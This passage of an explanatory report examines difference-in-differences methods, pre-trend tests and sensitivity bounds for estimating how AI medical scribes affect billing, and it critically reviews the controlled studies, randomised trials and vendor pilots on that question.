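The newer methods also draw event-study charts in different ways. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated 26 periods of data for 100 units, half of which adopted a treatment on the same date. The treatment had no effect, but the adopters' outcome rose 0.5 more per period than the others' throughout. An accurate chart would show a straight line through the adoption date. The table gives the values from Roth's formulas, without random noise.

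| Periods since adoption | −10 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional event-study regression | −4.5 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna, default settings in R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Imputation, default settings in Stata | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.25 | 6.25 | 8.75 |

The traditional chart is a straight line. The Callaway and Sant'Anna chart is flat and then bends upwards at adoption, which many readers would take as a real effect. The bend appears because each point before adoption shows the change since the previous period, while each point after adoption shows the change since the last period before adoption. The imputation chart drops at adoption because its earlier points show the change since the first period of the study, while its later points show the change from the average of all the periods before adoption.

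Callaway and Sant'Anna's software can use the same baseline for every point, with the option "universal" in R or "long2" in Stata, and the chart then matches the traditional one. For imputation, Roth suggests measuring every point relative to the pre-adoption average. This restores the straight line but makes the points before adoption average zero. Sun and Abraham's method already matches the traditional chart when everyone adopts at once. A reader who sees a kink in a chart about AI scribes should therefore check the software settings used to make the chart.

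### The price in precision

The newer methods make fewer comparisons, so their estimates are noisier. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, applied the old and new methods to the same published studies. Standard errors were on average 40% larger with a Callaway and Sant'Anna-type estimator and 9% larger with imputation. A study would need about twice as many clinics to offset a 40% larger standard error.

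Some economists think the old regression is still worth using. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) argues that it is probably unbiased, and considerably more precise, if the effect develops in the same way in every adoption group. This applies to the event-study version, not to the version with a single β, which failed in the clinic example even though both groups started with the same $4.

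*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) objects to the words "clean" and "forbidden", and argues that negative weights don't necessarily disqualify an estimate. Parallel trends is also at best an approximation, so researchers have to trade one possible error against another. This is reasonable when effects are roughly constant. But the size of the error from negative weights depends on how much the effects change, which researchers can't judge without estimating them separately.

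### How often it changes published results

Hull used AI agents to search ten economics journals and reran 1,430 analyses from 116 papers. The standard and newer estimates had a correlation of about 0.9. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with Callaway and Sant'Anna-type estimators and in 12.0% with imputation, but in most of these cases the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Allowing for noise, Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant standard estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4% or 0.7%, depending on the newer method. In the typical study, negative weights made up 1.4% of the total weight.

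*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed 49 political science studies, 13 of them with staggered treatment. According to the project's web page, *Open Science*, the newer methods gave qualitatively similar but highly variable results, and many of the studies were too small to support their conclusions once the researchers allowed for varying effects and trends that were not exactly parallel.

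The problem is worse in business research. Baker, Larcker and Wang documented in 2022 how common staggered designs are in finance and accounting. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) followed Hull's procedure to rerun 355 analyses from 40 papers in two management and marketing journals.

| | Economics (Hull) | Business (Proserpio) |
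|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the old regression, Callaway and Sant'Anna type | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the old regression, imputation | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Sign changes, Callaway and Sant'Anna type | 14.9% | 25.1% |
| Sign changes, imputation | 12.0% | 18.0% |

The business comparisons come from fewer than 30 papers, so a single paper can change the figures a lot. Most of the disagreement was in datasets where units enter or leave during the study. In the datasets where they didn't, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.99. Units also enter and leave claims data, because clinics open, close and merge, and patients change insurers. The choice of software matters too, because one program keeps only units with data for every period, while another keeps any unit with data for the two periods being compared. In one of Proserpio's datasets, two ways of handling the missing units gave effects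 with opposite signs.

Checking only whether the sign changes is also a lenient test for studies of cost. In the clinic example, $4 and $6.67 have the same sign, so they would count as agreeing under Hull's method, but an insurer who relied on the $4 figure would underestimate its extra bill by 40%. Proserpio also counted differences in size, and about a quarter of the comparisons differed by more than chance would explain.

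### Why AI tools are a difficult case

The regression works when effects are constant over time. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) points out that this rules out effects that change with time since treatment and effects that change with the calendar date. The effects of AI tools are likely to change in both ways. An AI scribe's effect grows with time since adoption, as doctors learn to use it and more of their colleagues start using it. Vendor updates change the effect at every clinic on the same day, and an insurer's decision to downcode claims can reduce it everywhere at once.

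The table below shows the estimate the regression would give in each case. The three effects are those on early adopters in period 2, early adopters in period 3, and late adopters in period 3.

| What happens | Three true effects | True average | Regression with never-adopters | Regression without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $4, $4, $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Doctors improve with practice | $4, $12, $4 | $6.67 | $4 | $0 |
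| An update in period 3 improves the tool | $4, $12, $12 | $9.33 | $8 | $4 |
| Insurers cancel the gain from period 3 on | $4, $0, $0 | $1.33 | $2 | $4 |

The regression's estimate is too low for a tool that is getting better at raising payments, and too high for one whose effect insurers have learned to block. In the last row, which has no never-adopters, the estimate is three times the true average.

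Separate group-time effects also help distinguish the effect of practice from that of software updates. Late adopters should start at $4, as the early adopters did, if only practice matters, and at $12 if an update made the difference. This comparison works only if the two groups would have responded in the same way to the same software. Goodman-Bacon notes that programmes often start in the places with the most to gain, and a health system might similarly give the scribe first to the clinics where it expects the most extra revenue.

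Hull's reassuring results may not carry over to AI scribes, because in the studies he reran, an average of about 40% of the units never received the treatment. Imputation changed the sign of the estimate less often in studies where that share was higher. Proserpio found much worse agreement in the few business papers with no never-adopters, where the correlations with the old regression were 0.33 and −0.05. Scribes are spreading fast enough that a study of large American health systems could soon have no never-adopters either. The newer estimators would then give no estimate for the periods after the last group adopts, while the old regression would still produce a number.

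## What if the adopters were already on a different path?

The newer estimators use better comparison clinics than the old regression, but they still rely on the assumption of parallel trends. That assumption is doubtful for AI tools because hospitals and doctors mostly decide for themselves when to adopt them, often for reasons that also affect their billing.

### Why hospitals and doctors adopt when they do

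A hospital may buy coding software because it is short of money. HFMA's *Why AI is such a promising tool* (2026) recommends AI to hospitals on "razor-thin" margins and estimates that hospitals lose 3% to 5% of net revenue a year through missed billing and underpayment. In McKinsey's *Healthcare revenue cycle management at a strategic turning point*, 51% of provider leaders surveyed in 2025 called AI and advanced technology a priority, up from 33% in 2024. Their main billing concerns were denied claims (57%) and the accuracy of notes and codes (56%). A hospital with those concerns will probably also retrain its coders or hire a consultant in the same year, and either can raise its billing.

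Buying after a bad year can also bias the estimate. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, cites the economist Orley Ashenfelter's 1978 observation that people's earnings fell just before they entered job training. If their earnings would have partly recovered anyway, a simple comparison makes the training look better than it was. Suppose a clinic usually receives $100 per visit but slips to $97 because two coders resign. It buys software, fills the two posts and returns to $100, while the comparison clinics stay at $100 throughout. Difference-in-differences would attribute the $3 gain per visit to the software, even if it did nothing.

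Thin margins can't be the only reason hospitals adopt AI, though. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among the fifth with the highest operating margins, 26% were neither using generative AI nor planning to within a year, against 48% of the others. Major teaching hospitals were twice as likely to be using it as non-teaching ones (54% against 26%), and hospitals in multihospital systems were more than twice as likely as independent ones. The survey covers all generative AI in the electronic record, so poorer hospitals could still be more likely to buy coding software. Either way, adopters differ from other hospitals in ways that could affect how fast their billing grows.

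The keenest doctors in a health system usually adopt a new tool first. Sutter Health hand-picked the 100 clinicians in its pilot, including clinical leaders and informatics champions, according to Stults, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) offered an AI scribe to 2,018 physicians and let each choose when to start. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found little difference between adopters and non-adopters before adoption, but they still list self-selection as a limitation and call for randomised studies. A doctor might ask for a scribe because she is taking on more patients that year, and her billing would then have risen even without the scribe.

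*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that attending physicians in Stanford's emergency department decide for each patient whether to switch the AI scribe on. A review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, reports that emergency physicians tend to use scribes for less urgent cases. Comparing visits with and without the scribe would then compare easier patients with harder ones.

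Other changes also arrive with the tool. When UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, installed an AI scribe in 2024, it also simplified its template for clinic notes and dropped a list of the diagnoses entered during the visit. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%, then recovered to 80% after staff restored the list and retrained the doctors. A researcher with only claims data and a launch date could have blamed the AI for errors caused by the template change.

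Payment rules can do the same if the two groups have different kinds of clinics. In 2026, Medicare's rates moved in opposite directions for doctors' own offices and hospital-run clinics. If most adopters that year were doctors' offices and most comparators were hospital-run clinics, the rate changes would look like an effect of the AI tools. The 2021 change in visit-coding rules creates a similar risk for studies that span it.

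### What a test of earlier trends misses

Researchers usually defend parallel trends by showing that the event-study chart is flat before adoption. The usual test is whether any point before adoption differs significantly from zero. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined how well this test protects against bias. He found 70 papers with such charts in three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018, and could re-examine 12 of them. For each, he calculated how steep a steady divergence between the groups would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A divergence that steep would often have produced a bias about as large as the average effect the paper reported, and sometimes larger. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a divergence its data could rule out.

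An invented example shows why the test is weak. A study covers the quarter just before adoption, which is the baseline, and the quarters on either side of it. The estimated changes from the baseline each have a standard error of $1. The scribe has no effect, but the adopters' payments are rising by $2 a quarter more than the comparators'. The true values on the chart are therefore −$2 before the baseline and +$2 after adoption. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is more than $1.96 from zero, which happens about half the time. The test therefore misses the divergence in about half of such studies, and about half find a significant effect of the scribe, although only 5% should.

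Discarding the studies that fail the test increases the average bias in those that remain. The test and the effect estimate both use the same baseline quarter. If the adopters' payments happen to be low in that quarter, the rise before it looks small, so the study is more likely to pass, and the rise after it looks large. If every quarter is equally noisy, the studies that pass overstate the effect by $2.41 on average, compared with $2 for all the studies. Roth found this extra bias in most of the 12 papers' designs. For a divergence that the test would catch half the time, it increased the bias in the average effect by as much as 48% and the bias in the first period's effect by as much as 103%.

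Whether journals should insist on a flat chart depends on how common such divergences are. Suppose half of all studies have the $2 divergence and the rest have none. The average bias is $1 if journals publish every study and $0.81 if they publish only those with a flat chart. If nine in ten studies have the divergence, requiring a flat chart raises the average bias from $1.80 to $1.98. Scribe studies in which doctors choose their own start dates may well be closer to the second case.

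Roth's calculations cover only steady divergences and published papers, which may have unusually weak tests if journals prefer flat charts. But the problem can persist in large samples. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that a test detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. If payments have a standard deviation of $30, that divergence is $1.50 per period, or $6 after four periods.

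More years of data from before adoption help, as a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues, because any difference in trends has had longer to appear. They help less when the cause of the difference is recent. If a hospital overhauls its billing office, ten earlier years without a difference in trends are little evidence of what would happen in the year of the overhaul.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, think criticism of pre-tests has gone too far, since nobody should trust a comparison between groups that were plainly diverging. They propose that researchers first set the largest divergence they would accept, then test whether the actual divergence is smaller. If it is too large, the researchers report no estimate. If it is small enough, they assume that later divergence is no worse and widen the confidence interval accordingly. Mikhaeil and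 Harshaw tried this with three outcomes of a pilot reform of local government in Vietnam. Two passed, and their intervals included zero. The third, whether a district had an agricultural centre, had diverged too much beforehand, so they gave no estimate. The method is sensible, but a study of scribes would have to justify its limit in dollars before looking at the data.

### Bounding the error

A researcher can also drop the pass mark and calculate how wrong the estimate could be. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, measure how much the gap between adopters and comparators moved from one period to the next before adoption, and assume that without the tool it would have moved by at most some multiple of that afterwards. Let δₜ be the part of the gap in period *t* that the tool did not cause, measured from the last period before adoption. The assumption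 is

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ *M* × (the largest change in the gap between adjacent periods before adoption).

With *M* = 0 the trends are exactly parallel. With *M* = 1, later deviations can be as large as the largest earlier one.

In the clinic example, the estimated effects for early adopters were $4 in their first period with the scribe and $12 in their second. Suppose longer records show that, before adoption, the gap had never moved by more than $1 between adjacent periods. Ignoring sampling error, the first estimate can then be wrong by up to *M* × $1, and the second by up to twice that, because deviations can add up.

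| Largest later deviation, as a multiple of the largest earlier one (*M*) | Effect in first period | Effect in second period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | $12 |
| 1 | $3 to $5 | $10 to $14 |
| 2 | $2 to $6 | $8 to $16 |
| 4 | $0 to $8 | $4 to $20 |
| 6 | −$2 to $10 | $0 to $24 |

If later deviations are no larger than earlier ones (*M* = 1), the scribe raised payments by $3 to $5 in the first period. The conclusion that it raised payments at all holds for deviations up to four times as large. The second-period result holds under even larger deviations, but only because the effect tripled. If the effect had stayed at $4, the range for the fourth period would be $0 to $8 even with *M* = 1. A claim that AI has raised spending for years therefore needs stronger evidence of parallel trends than a claim about its first quarter.

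Rambachan and Roth offer another version for groups that diverge steadily. Suppose the gap had been growing by exactly $1 every period. If it would have kept growing at that rate, the scribe's first-period effect is $3. If the rate could have risen or fallen by up to $0.50, the effect is between $2.50 and $3.50. This range is narrower and lower than $3 to $5 because it accounts for the direction of the earlier trend.

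With real data, the earlier deviations are estimates, so the ranges have to be wider. Rambachan and Roth's software, HonestDiD, accounts for this and also works with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimates.

The bounds depend on *M*, which has no correct value. A single odd quarter, such as spring 2020, can also set the largest earlier deviation. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) suggests using the average or another weighting of the earlier deviations. A study with only two earlier quarters is less likely to include a large deviation, so it can look sturdier than a study with ten. The bounds also don't help if the hospital replaced its billing department in the month it bought the software, unless something of similar size happened earlier.

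### Changes that begin before the launch

A gap that opens before adoption could mean that the groups were on different trends, or that clinics had started to respond to a tool they knew was coming. Fenaroli shows that the data alone can't tell these apart, although they have opposite implications for the estimate. For the first period with the tool,

effect = estimate + (early response in the baseline period) − (deviation from parallel trends since then).

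Suppose the estimate is $4 and the adopters' payments had risen by an extra $1 in the quarter before launch. If a documentation course caused that $1, the effect is $5. If the $1 was part of a trend that continued, the effect is $3.

People can also respond before a change takes effect, which can lower the baseline. Congress created Medicare's drug benefit two years before it began, and patients may have put off buying drugs until they were covered. Fenaroli re-examined a study that found the benefit raised drug spending. Allowing for postponed purchases made the finding easier to overturn, though it still held if later deviations from parallel trends were no larger than the largest earlier one. A clinic expecting new software could similarly leave a coder's job vacant before the software arrives.

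An earlier baseline removes the effect of changes adopters make in anticipation, but the trends then have to be parallel for longer. Not announcing the adoption date also helps limit those changes. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies a hospital network that did not tell physicians in advance exactly when they would get a scribe. But the managers who set the dates knew them and could have prepared the billing office.

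### Letting chance decide who gets the tool

Randomisation removes the link between a doctor's reasons for adopting and when they start. UW Health could not train everyone at once, so it randomly assigned 66 clinicians in eight specialties to three waves of about 22, and used those still waiting as the comparison group. Everyone got the scribe in the end, which makes this design easy for a health system to accept. But once the third wave starts, no comparison group is left, so the trial can't measure long-run effects. Afshar and colleagues also excluded clinicians who saw fewer than 20 patients a week or wouldn't give up an existing scribe, and those groups might bill differently.

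Randomising access keeps a comparison group until the end of the trial. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Comparing the groups gives the effect of being offered a scribe, though spillovers could distort this estimate if doctors in different groups share a coder or swap advice.

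Both trials are small for a study of billing. If the change in doctors' average payments per visit from one half-year to the next had a standard deviation of $10, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 98 doctors in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a $4 effect. The 238-physician trial had about 79 in each group, and UW Health chose its sample of 66 to measure clinicians' well-being. A trial that finds no significant change in billing could therefore easily have missed one that matters to an insurer.

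When nobody randomised access, a shortage of licences can partly substitute for an experiment. If 300 doctors ask for a scribe and the system has 200 licences, the 100 on the waiting list also wanted one, so they can serve as a comparison group. Allocating the licences by lottery would make this a proper experiment. Allocating them in order of sign-up is weaker, because the keenest doctors sign up first. Researchers also need to know why doctors lose licences. UW Health used a minimum usage rate of 48% to guide who held them, so doctors who kept their licences would tend to be heavier users than those who didn't, which would bias a comparison between the two groups.

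Start dates set by management are usually better than dates chosen by doctors. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a university health system where 31 physicians piloted a scribe in July 2024. The system then offered it to all its primary and specialty care physicians in four waves from October to January, and to others on request after that. A researcher could use the four waves and leave out the pilot and the later requests. Aslim and colleagues use the date when each physician became eligible, whether or not the physician then used the scribe. That removes the doctors' own choice of date, but they don't report that the network chose the order at random. If the network began with its busiest or fastest-growing practices, the physicians who became eligible first may already have been on a different path.

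### Adoption that a vendor or a merger forces

A hospital sometimes gets a tool because another company made the decision. A records vendor may switch on a feature for all its customers, or a health system may buy an independent hospital and install the software it uses elsewhere. The adoption date then depends less on the hospital's own finances.

Such cases should be common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* used a 2025 survey and found that the strongest predictors of adoption were belonging to a health system and using Epic, the largest vendor of hospital records. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got the tool only from their records vendor. In the 2024 survey, 49% of Epic's hospitals used generative AI, compared with 16% of those that used its rival Oracle.

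But a vendor's release reaches all its customers on the same day, along with everything else in the update. The comparison hospitals must therefore use other vendors, and they tend to be different kinds of hospitals. Mergers have staggered dates, but they change more besides the tool, because a new owner also brings its own insurer contracts and billing staff. A researcher could compare mergers where the buyer had the tool with mergers where it didn't, provided the two kinds of buyer otherwise change billing in similar ways.

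### Payers, visits and outcomes that should not change

Researchers can compare stays within an adopting hospital by how they are paid. Some insurers pay a flat amount per day instead of by DRG, so an extra complication code earns the hospital nothing from them. Suppose the share of DRG-paid stays with a complication code rises by 5 points at adopters and 2 at other hospitals, a difference of 3. Among stays paid by the day, it rises by 2 points at adopters and 1 at other hospitals, a difference of 1. If sicker patients or better-trained coders caused that 1-point difference, and affected both kinds of stay equally, subtracting it leaves 2 points attributable to the tool.

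The weakness is that coding software reads every chart, regardless of who pays. If the tool itself caused the 1-point rise among stays paid by the day, the subtraction removes part of its effect, and the correct estimate is 3 points. The 2 points would then be the extra coding that appears only where it raises payment, which is useful to know but is not the tool's full effect.

Visit types have the same difficulty. Medicare's annual wellness visit has no levels for a scribe to raise, but the scribe can document a medical problem that justifies billing a second service on the same day. Researchers should therefore count everything billed that day before treating wellness visits as unaffected.

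Researchers can also check placebo outcomes, which the tool could not plausibly change. In a scribe study, these could be patients' average age and how far they live from the clinic. If adopters' patients suddenly become older in the quarter of adoption, part of the rise in billing probably reflects the change in patients. If these outcomes don't change, there is less reason to worry, but the test can be as weak as the test of earlier trends. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated placebo outcomes should expect about one to fail by chance.

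Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, use such a variable to correct the estimate. It must respond to the hidden cause but not to the tool. Suppose adopters' patients may be getting sicker, and an index built from routine blood tests tracks this. Before adoption, the adopters' index rose by 2 points more than the comparators', and their payments by $1 more. If the gap in the index widens by another 4 points after adoption, sicker patients account for about $2 of the later rise in adopters' payments relative to the comparators'. The correction fails if the scribe changes the index, for example by prompting doctors to order more tests, or if something other than sickness is driving the billing.

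### When only a few health systems adopt

None of these designs helps much if the study has very few independent adopters, because clustered standard errors are then unreliable. Roth and colleagues review alternatives, including a permutation test. The researcher pretends that a different set of systems had adopted the tool, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this for every possible set. The p-value is the share of sets, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the actual estimate.

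The number of possible sets limits how small the p-value can be, however large the effect.

| Health systems in the study | Adopters | Possible sets of adopters | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.03 |

When half the systems adopt, swapping the adopters and the comparators gives an estimate of the same size with the opposite sign, so at least two sets of adopters always count toward the two-sided p-value. With one adopter and nine comparators, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The test also assumes that the systems are interchangeable. A small system's average payment varies more than a large one's, so a small adopter will look exceptional too often.

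A study inside one system avoids this by comparing doctors, but it answers a narrower question. Holmgren and colleagues clustered by physician, which is appropriate because each UCSF physician chose when to start. Their confidence interval accounts for chance differences among UCSF's doctors, but not for how the result might differ at a system with other insurers or another billing office. Aslim and colleagues also clustered by physician, although the network set the dates. If the network made whole departments eligible together, their intervals are too narrow.

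### Checks for any study

- Who chose the adoption date, and what else changed at the adopters in the same quarter?
- How large a divergence in dollars could the test of earlier trends have missed, and how does that compare with the estimated effect?
- How large would later deviations have to be, relative to the largest earlier one, to erase the finding in each period after adoption?
- When did the clinics learn that the tool was coming, and does the baseline come before that date?
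- In a randomised study, did the researchers keep every doctor in the group they were assigned to, and could the study have detected an effect large enough to matter to payers?
- Did the placebo outcomes stay flat, and did the researchers choose them before seeing the results?
- How many separate decisions to adopt does the study contain?

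## What have controlled studies of AI in clinics found?

Researchers have compared clinicians with and without AI scribes at several American health systems. In the studies that measured billing, clinicians billed between $167 and about $1,130 more a month once they had a scribe. The lower end is more believable, because the largest estimate is inconsistent with the other figures in its own paper. None of the studies shows how much of the extra billing paid for extra care.

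### Small gains among volunteers

At UCSF, Holmgren and colleagues compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, using billing data from January 2023 to April 2025. They ran a two-way fixed effects regression. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and saw 0.80 more patients (0.05 to 1.56). Each visit carried 0.04 more RVUs on average. To put the weekly gain in dollars, the researchers multiplied it by 52 weeks and by Medicare's 2025 conversion factor:

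1.81 × 52 × $32.3465 = $3,044 a year per physician.

That is about $254 a month, less than the $300–500 a scribe costs. A physician who sees patients for only 46 weeks would bring in $2,693 a year.

The $3,044 may also be too low because the researchers probably counted only work RVUs, which make up roughly half of the payment in a doctor's own office. UCSF's summary reports gains of 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits, which implies that the average physician billed about 31 RVUs for about 29 visits a week. That is 1.1 RVUs per visit, less than the 1.30 work RVUs of a level 3 visit.

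If visits rose by 2.8% and RVUs by 5.8%, RVUs per visit rose by about 2.9%, so roughly half of the extra billing came from more visits and half from more billing per visit. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the increase per visit reflects more services, more accurate codes or upcoding.

The study's weakest point is that physicians chose whether and when to adopt AI. The estimates for the weeks before adoption are close to zero, which is reassuring, but the paper doesn't report how large a difference in trends those estimates could have missed. If adopters' billing had been growing 0.07 RVUs a week faster than other physicians', or about 0.2% of the average, the gap would have widened by 1.8 RVUs in 26 weeks.

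Two other choices probably lower the estimate. The regression adjusts for visit length, whether the physician billed by time, and an index of the patient's recorded illnesses over the previous year. A scribe can change all three, so adjusting for them may remove part of its effect. RVUs also kept rising after adoption, and the standard regression tends to underestimate effects that grow over time, although the many non-adopters at UCSF limit this error.

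Insurers denied the same share of claims from both groups. They may not have paid the higher codes in full, though, because an insurer that downcodes a claim pays it at a lower rate instead of denying it. The data also end six months before Cigna began its downcoding policy.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covered a larger group of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe. Clinicians with access saw 0.49 more patients a week (0.17 to 0.81), a rise of 1.7%. They also spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. The standard regression and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave similar results.

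After the first clinicians at each centre got a scribe, adopters' average fell from 28.2 visits a week to 26.8, while the average among the other clinicians fell from 26.3 to 24.5. The scribe therefore seems to have made a general decline in visits slightly smaller. Without a comparison group, it would have appeared to reduce visits.

Rotenstein and colleagues also estimated revenue, by multiplying each clinician's visits at each level by Medicare's 2025 rate for that level. Access to a scribe added $167 a month (interval $87 to $248). They suggest the increase could have come from more visits or from visits at higher levels. More visits seem the likelier source, because they alone could account for the whole increase. A gain of 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, and if half were level 3 and half level 4, Medicare would pay about $167 for them in a hospital-run clinic and $227 in a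 doctor's office. However, the interval is too wide to rule out some shift to higher levels.

The two studies are not independent. UCSF supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters in the five-centre study, and some of the same researchers worked on both. Another centre, Mass General Brigham, supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 non-adopters. The results held when the researchers left out each centre in turn, so they don't depend on any single centre. But clinicians at four of the five centres opted in, the same weakness as in the UCSF study. The estimates are also most reliable for the first five months.

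### A much larger estimate

Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 physicians at an academic network with six hospitals, using data from May 2024 to November 2025. The network made physicians eligible for Abridge, an AI scribe, on different dates. The researchers used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator to compare physicians who had become eligible with those still waiting. Eligible physicians had five or six more appointments a month, billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5, and produced 35 more work RVUs. The researchers describe this as a productivity gain of about 20%.

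The design is in some ways stronger than the other two because physicians didn't choose their own dates and the estimator avoids the forbidden comparisons. But 56% of eligible physicians used the scribe within a month and nearly all did within 14 months, so few were left to compare with by the end. The estimates for later months are therefore based on fewer people than the headline sample.

The larger problem is that the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Physicians averaged 226.8 work RVUs a month before eligibility, and 35 is 15% of that. The paper reports 21%, which would be 48 RVUs.

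The extra visits and higher visit levels also don't add up to 35 work RVUs. According to the paper, a level 3 visit carries 1.30 work RVUs and a level 5 visit 2.80. Six extra visits, three at each of those levels, add 12.3. Even if all six were level 5 and physicians also raised three existing visits from level 3 to level 5, which is more than the paper reports, the total would be only 21.3. About 14 or more work RVUs must have come from other sources, such as procedures, hospital work or visits with new patients, which carry more RVUs.

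The estimated gain also seems too large for how often physicians used the scribe. After becoming eligible, they drafted an average of 29 notes a month with it. An extra 35 work RVUs a month is 1.2 per note, almost as much as an additional level 3 visit for every note. Moving all of those visits from level 3 to level 4 would have added only 18. Something besides the scribe probably raised output when physicians became eligible, even though the paper's chart shows no difference in earlier trends. If the network trained physicians in billing or reorganised their schedules at the same time, the study's estimate would include the effects of those changes.

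### Was it real care?

Aslim and colleagues say that the shift to level 4 and 5 visits reflects care that physicians delivered "rather than an increase in coding intensity". They reason that a scribe records more of what happens in a visit. They also suggest that physicians may now be billing at the correct level for visits they used to undercode.

But coding intensity rises even when the higher code is correct. The argument supports the accuracy of the codes. Showing that clinicians provided more care would require separate evidence.

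The extra appointments are better evidence of more care. Physicians spent less time writing notes, so they had time for more patients. Six more visits a month, billed at level 3 or 4, are worth 8 to 12 work RVUs, or a quarter to a third of the 35 RVUs. The paper doesn't show that the rest was extra care.

No one reviewed charts, either. Physicians left 80–90% of the scribe's text unchanged, which could mean that the notes were accurate or that physicians weren't checking them. Physicians also have a financial reason not to object to a higher code, because their contracts typically combine a base salary with a bonus that depends largely on work RVUs.

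The network could test the claim better than most because it keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days. Independent coders could assign levels to a sample of visits from the transcripts alone and compare them with the levels the physicians billed. If the two agreed, the codes would be accurate. To find out whether care had changed, the researchers would also need recordings of visits by physicians still waiting for the scribe.

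### Pilots without a comparison group

Health systems usually report bigger gains from their own pilots. McLeod Health, which runs seven hospitals in the Carolinas, tested an AI scribe for 90 days from October 2024. Frost, Collier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* that it brought in an extra $2,629 per clinician per month, about 16 times the five-centre estimate.

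Only $379 of that came from higher visit levels. Level 4 visits rose by 3.8% (p = 0.05), and the changes at levels 3 and 5 could easily have been due to chance. The other $2,250 came from an 8.5% rise in visits with established patients, although McLeod's leaders had told clinicians to use the time saved to cut after-hours work rather than see more patients. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a seasonal change. If visits had risen by 1.7%, as in the five-centre study, the gain from extra visits would have been about $450.

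McLeod also chose clinicians likely to do well, limiting the pilot to the 30% most efficient at documentation. The analysis covers only the 23 of 49 clinicians who met its conditions, such as using the scribe in more than 20% of visits. This was a sensible way to test whether the tool worked, but the results are a poor guide to what an average clinician would bill.

The $2,629 gain and the $1,004 gain that the Peterson Health Technology Institute cited in April seem to come from the same health system, so they shouldn't count as two findings. *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains*, a Fierce Healthcare article about customers of the vendor Suki, describes a health system that initially gained $1,004 a month, net of the subscription cost, with an 18% rise in patient volume, and later gained $2,629. According to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce,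 2026), the institute cited the $1,004 again in October 2026, when it reported that scribes and billing tools are raising costs.

At FMOL Health in Louisiana, level 4 visits with established patients rose by 6.5% and revenue rose by $862 per user per month, again with no comparison group. The three controlled studies so far all use health systems' own records rather than insurers' claims. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* uses claims, but it only compares six systems before and after adoption, over a period that includes the 2021 change in coding rules.

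### What the randomised trials measured

Randomisation would remove the worry about volunteers, but the two randomised trials of scribes, both from 2025, were not designed to measure billing and were probably too small to detect a modest change in it. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, both products in the 238-physician trial lowered physicians' ratings of their workload, Microsoft's DAX Copilot by 39.9 points and Nabla by 31.7. Rotenstein and colleagues report that only one of the two reduced the time physicians spent on notes, by 9.5%. The UW Health trial, with 66 clinicians, found less time in the electronic record but no clear reduction in after-hours work.

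UW Health tracked the accuracy of diagnosis codes, which is how it noticed the problem with its new note template, but code accuracy does not measure payment.

The trials still help answer questions about cost because scribes would most likely lead to extra visits by saving time. If they save little time, large increases in visits need another explanation. The 2026 review's pooled estimate was a saving of 0.24 standard deviations in documentation time, with an interval from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. The review rates this evidence as low certainty.

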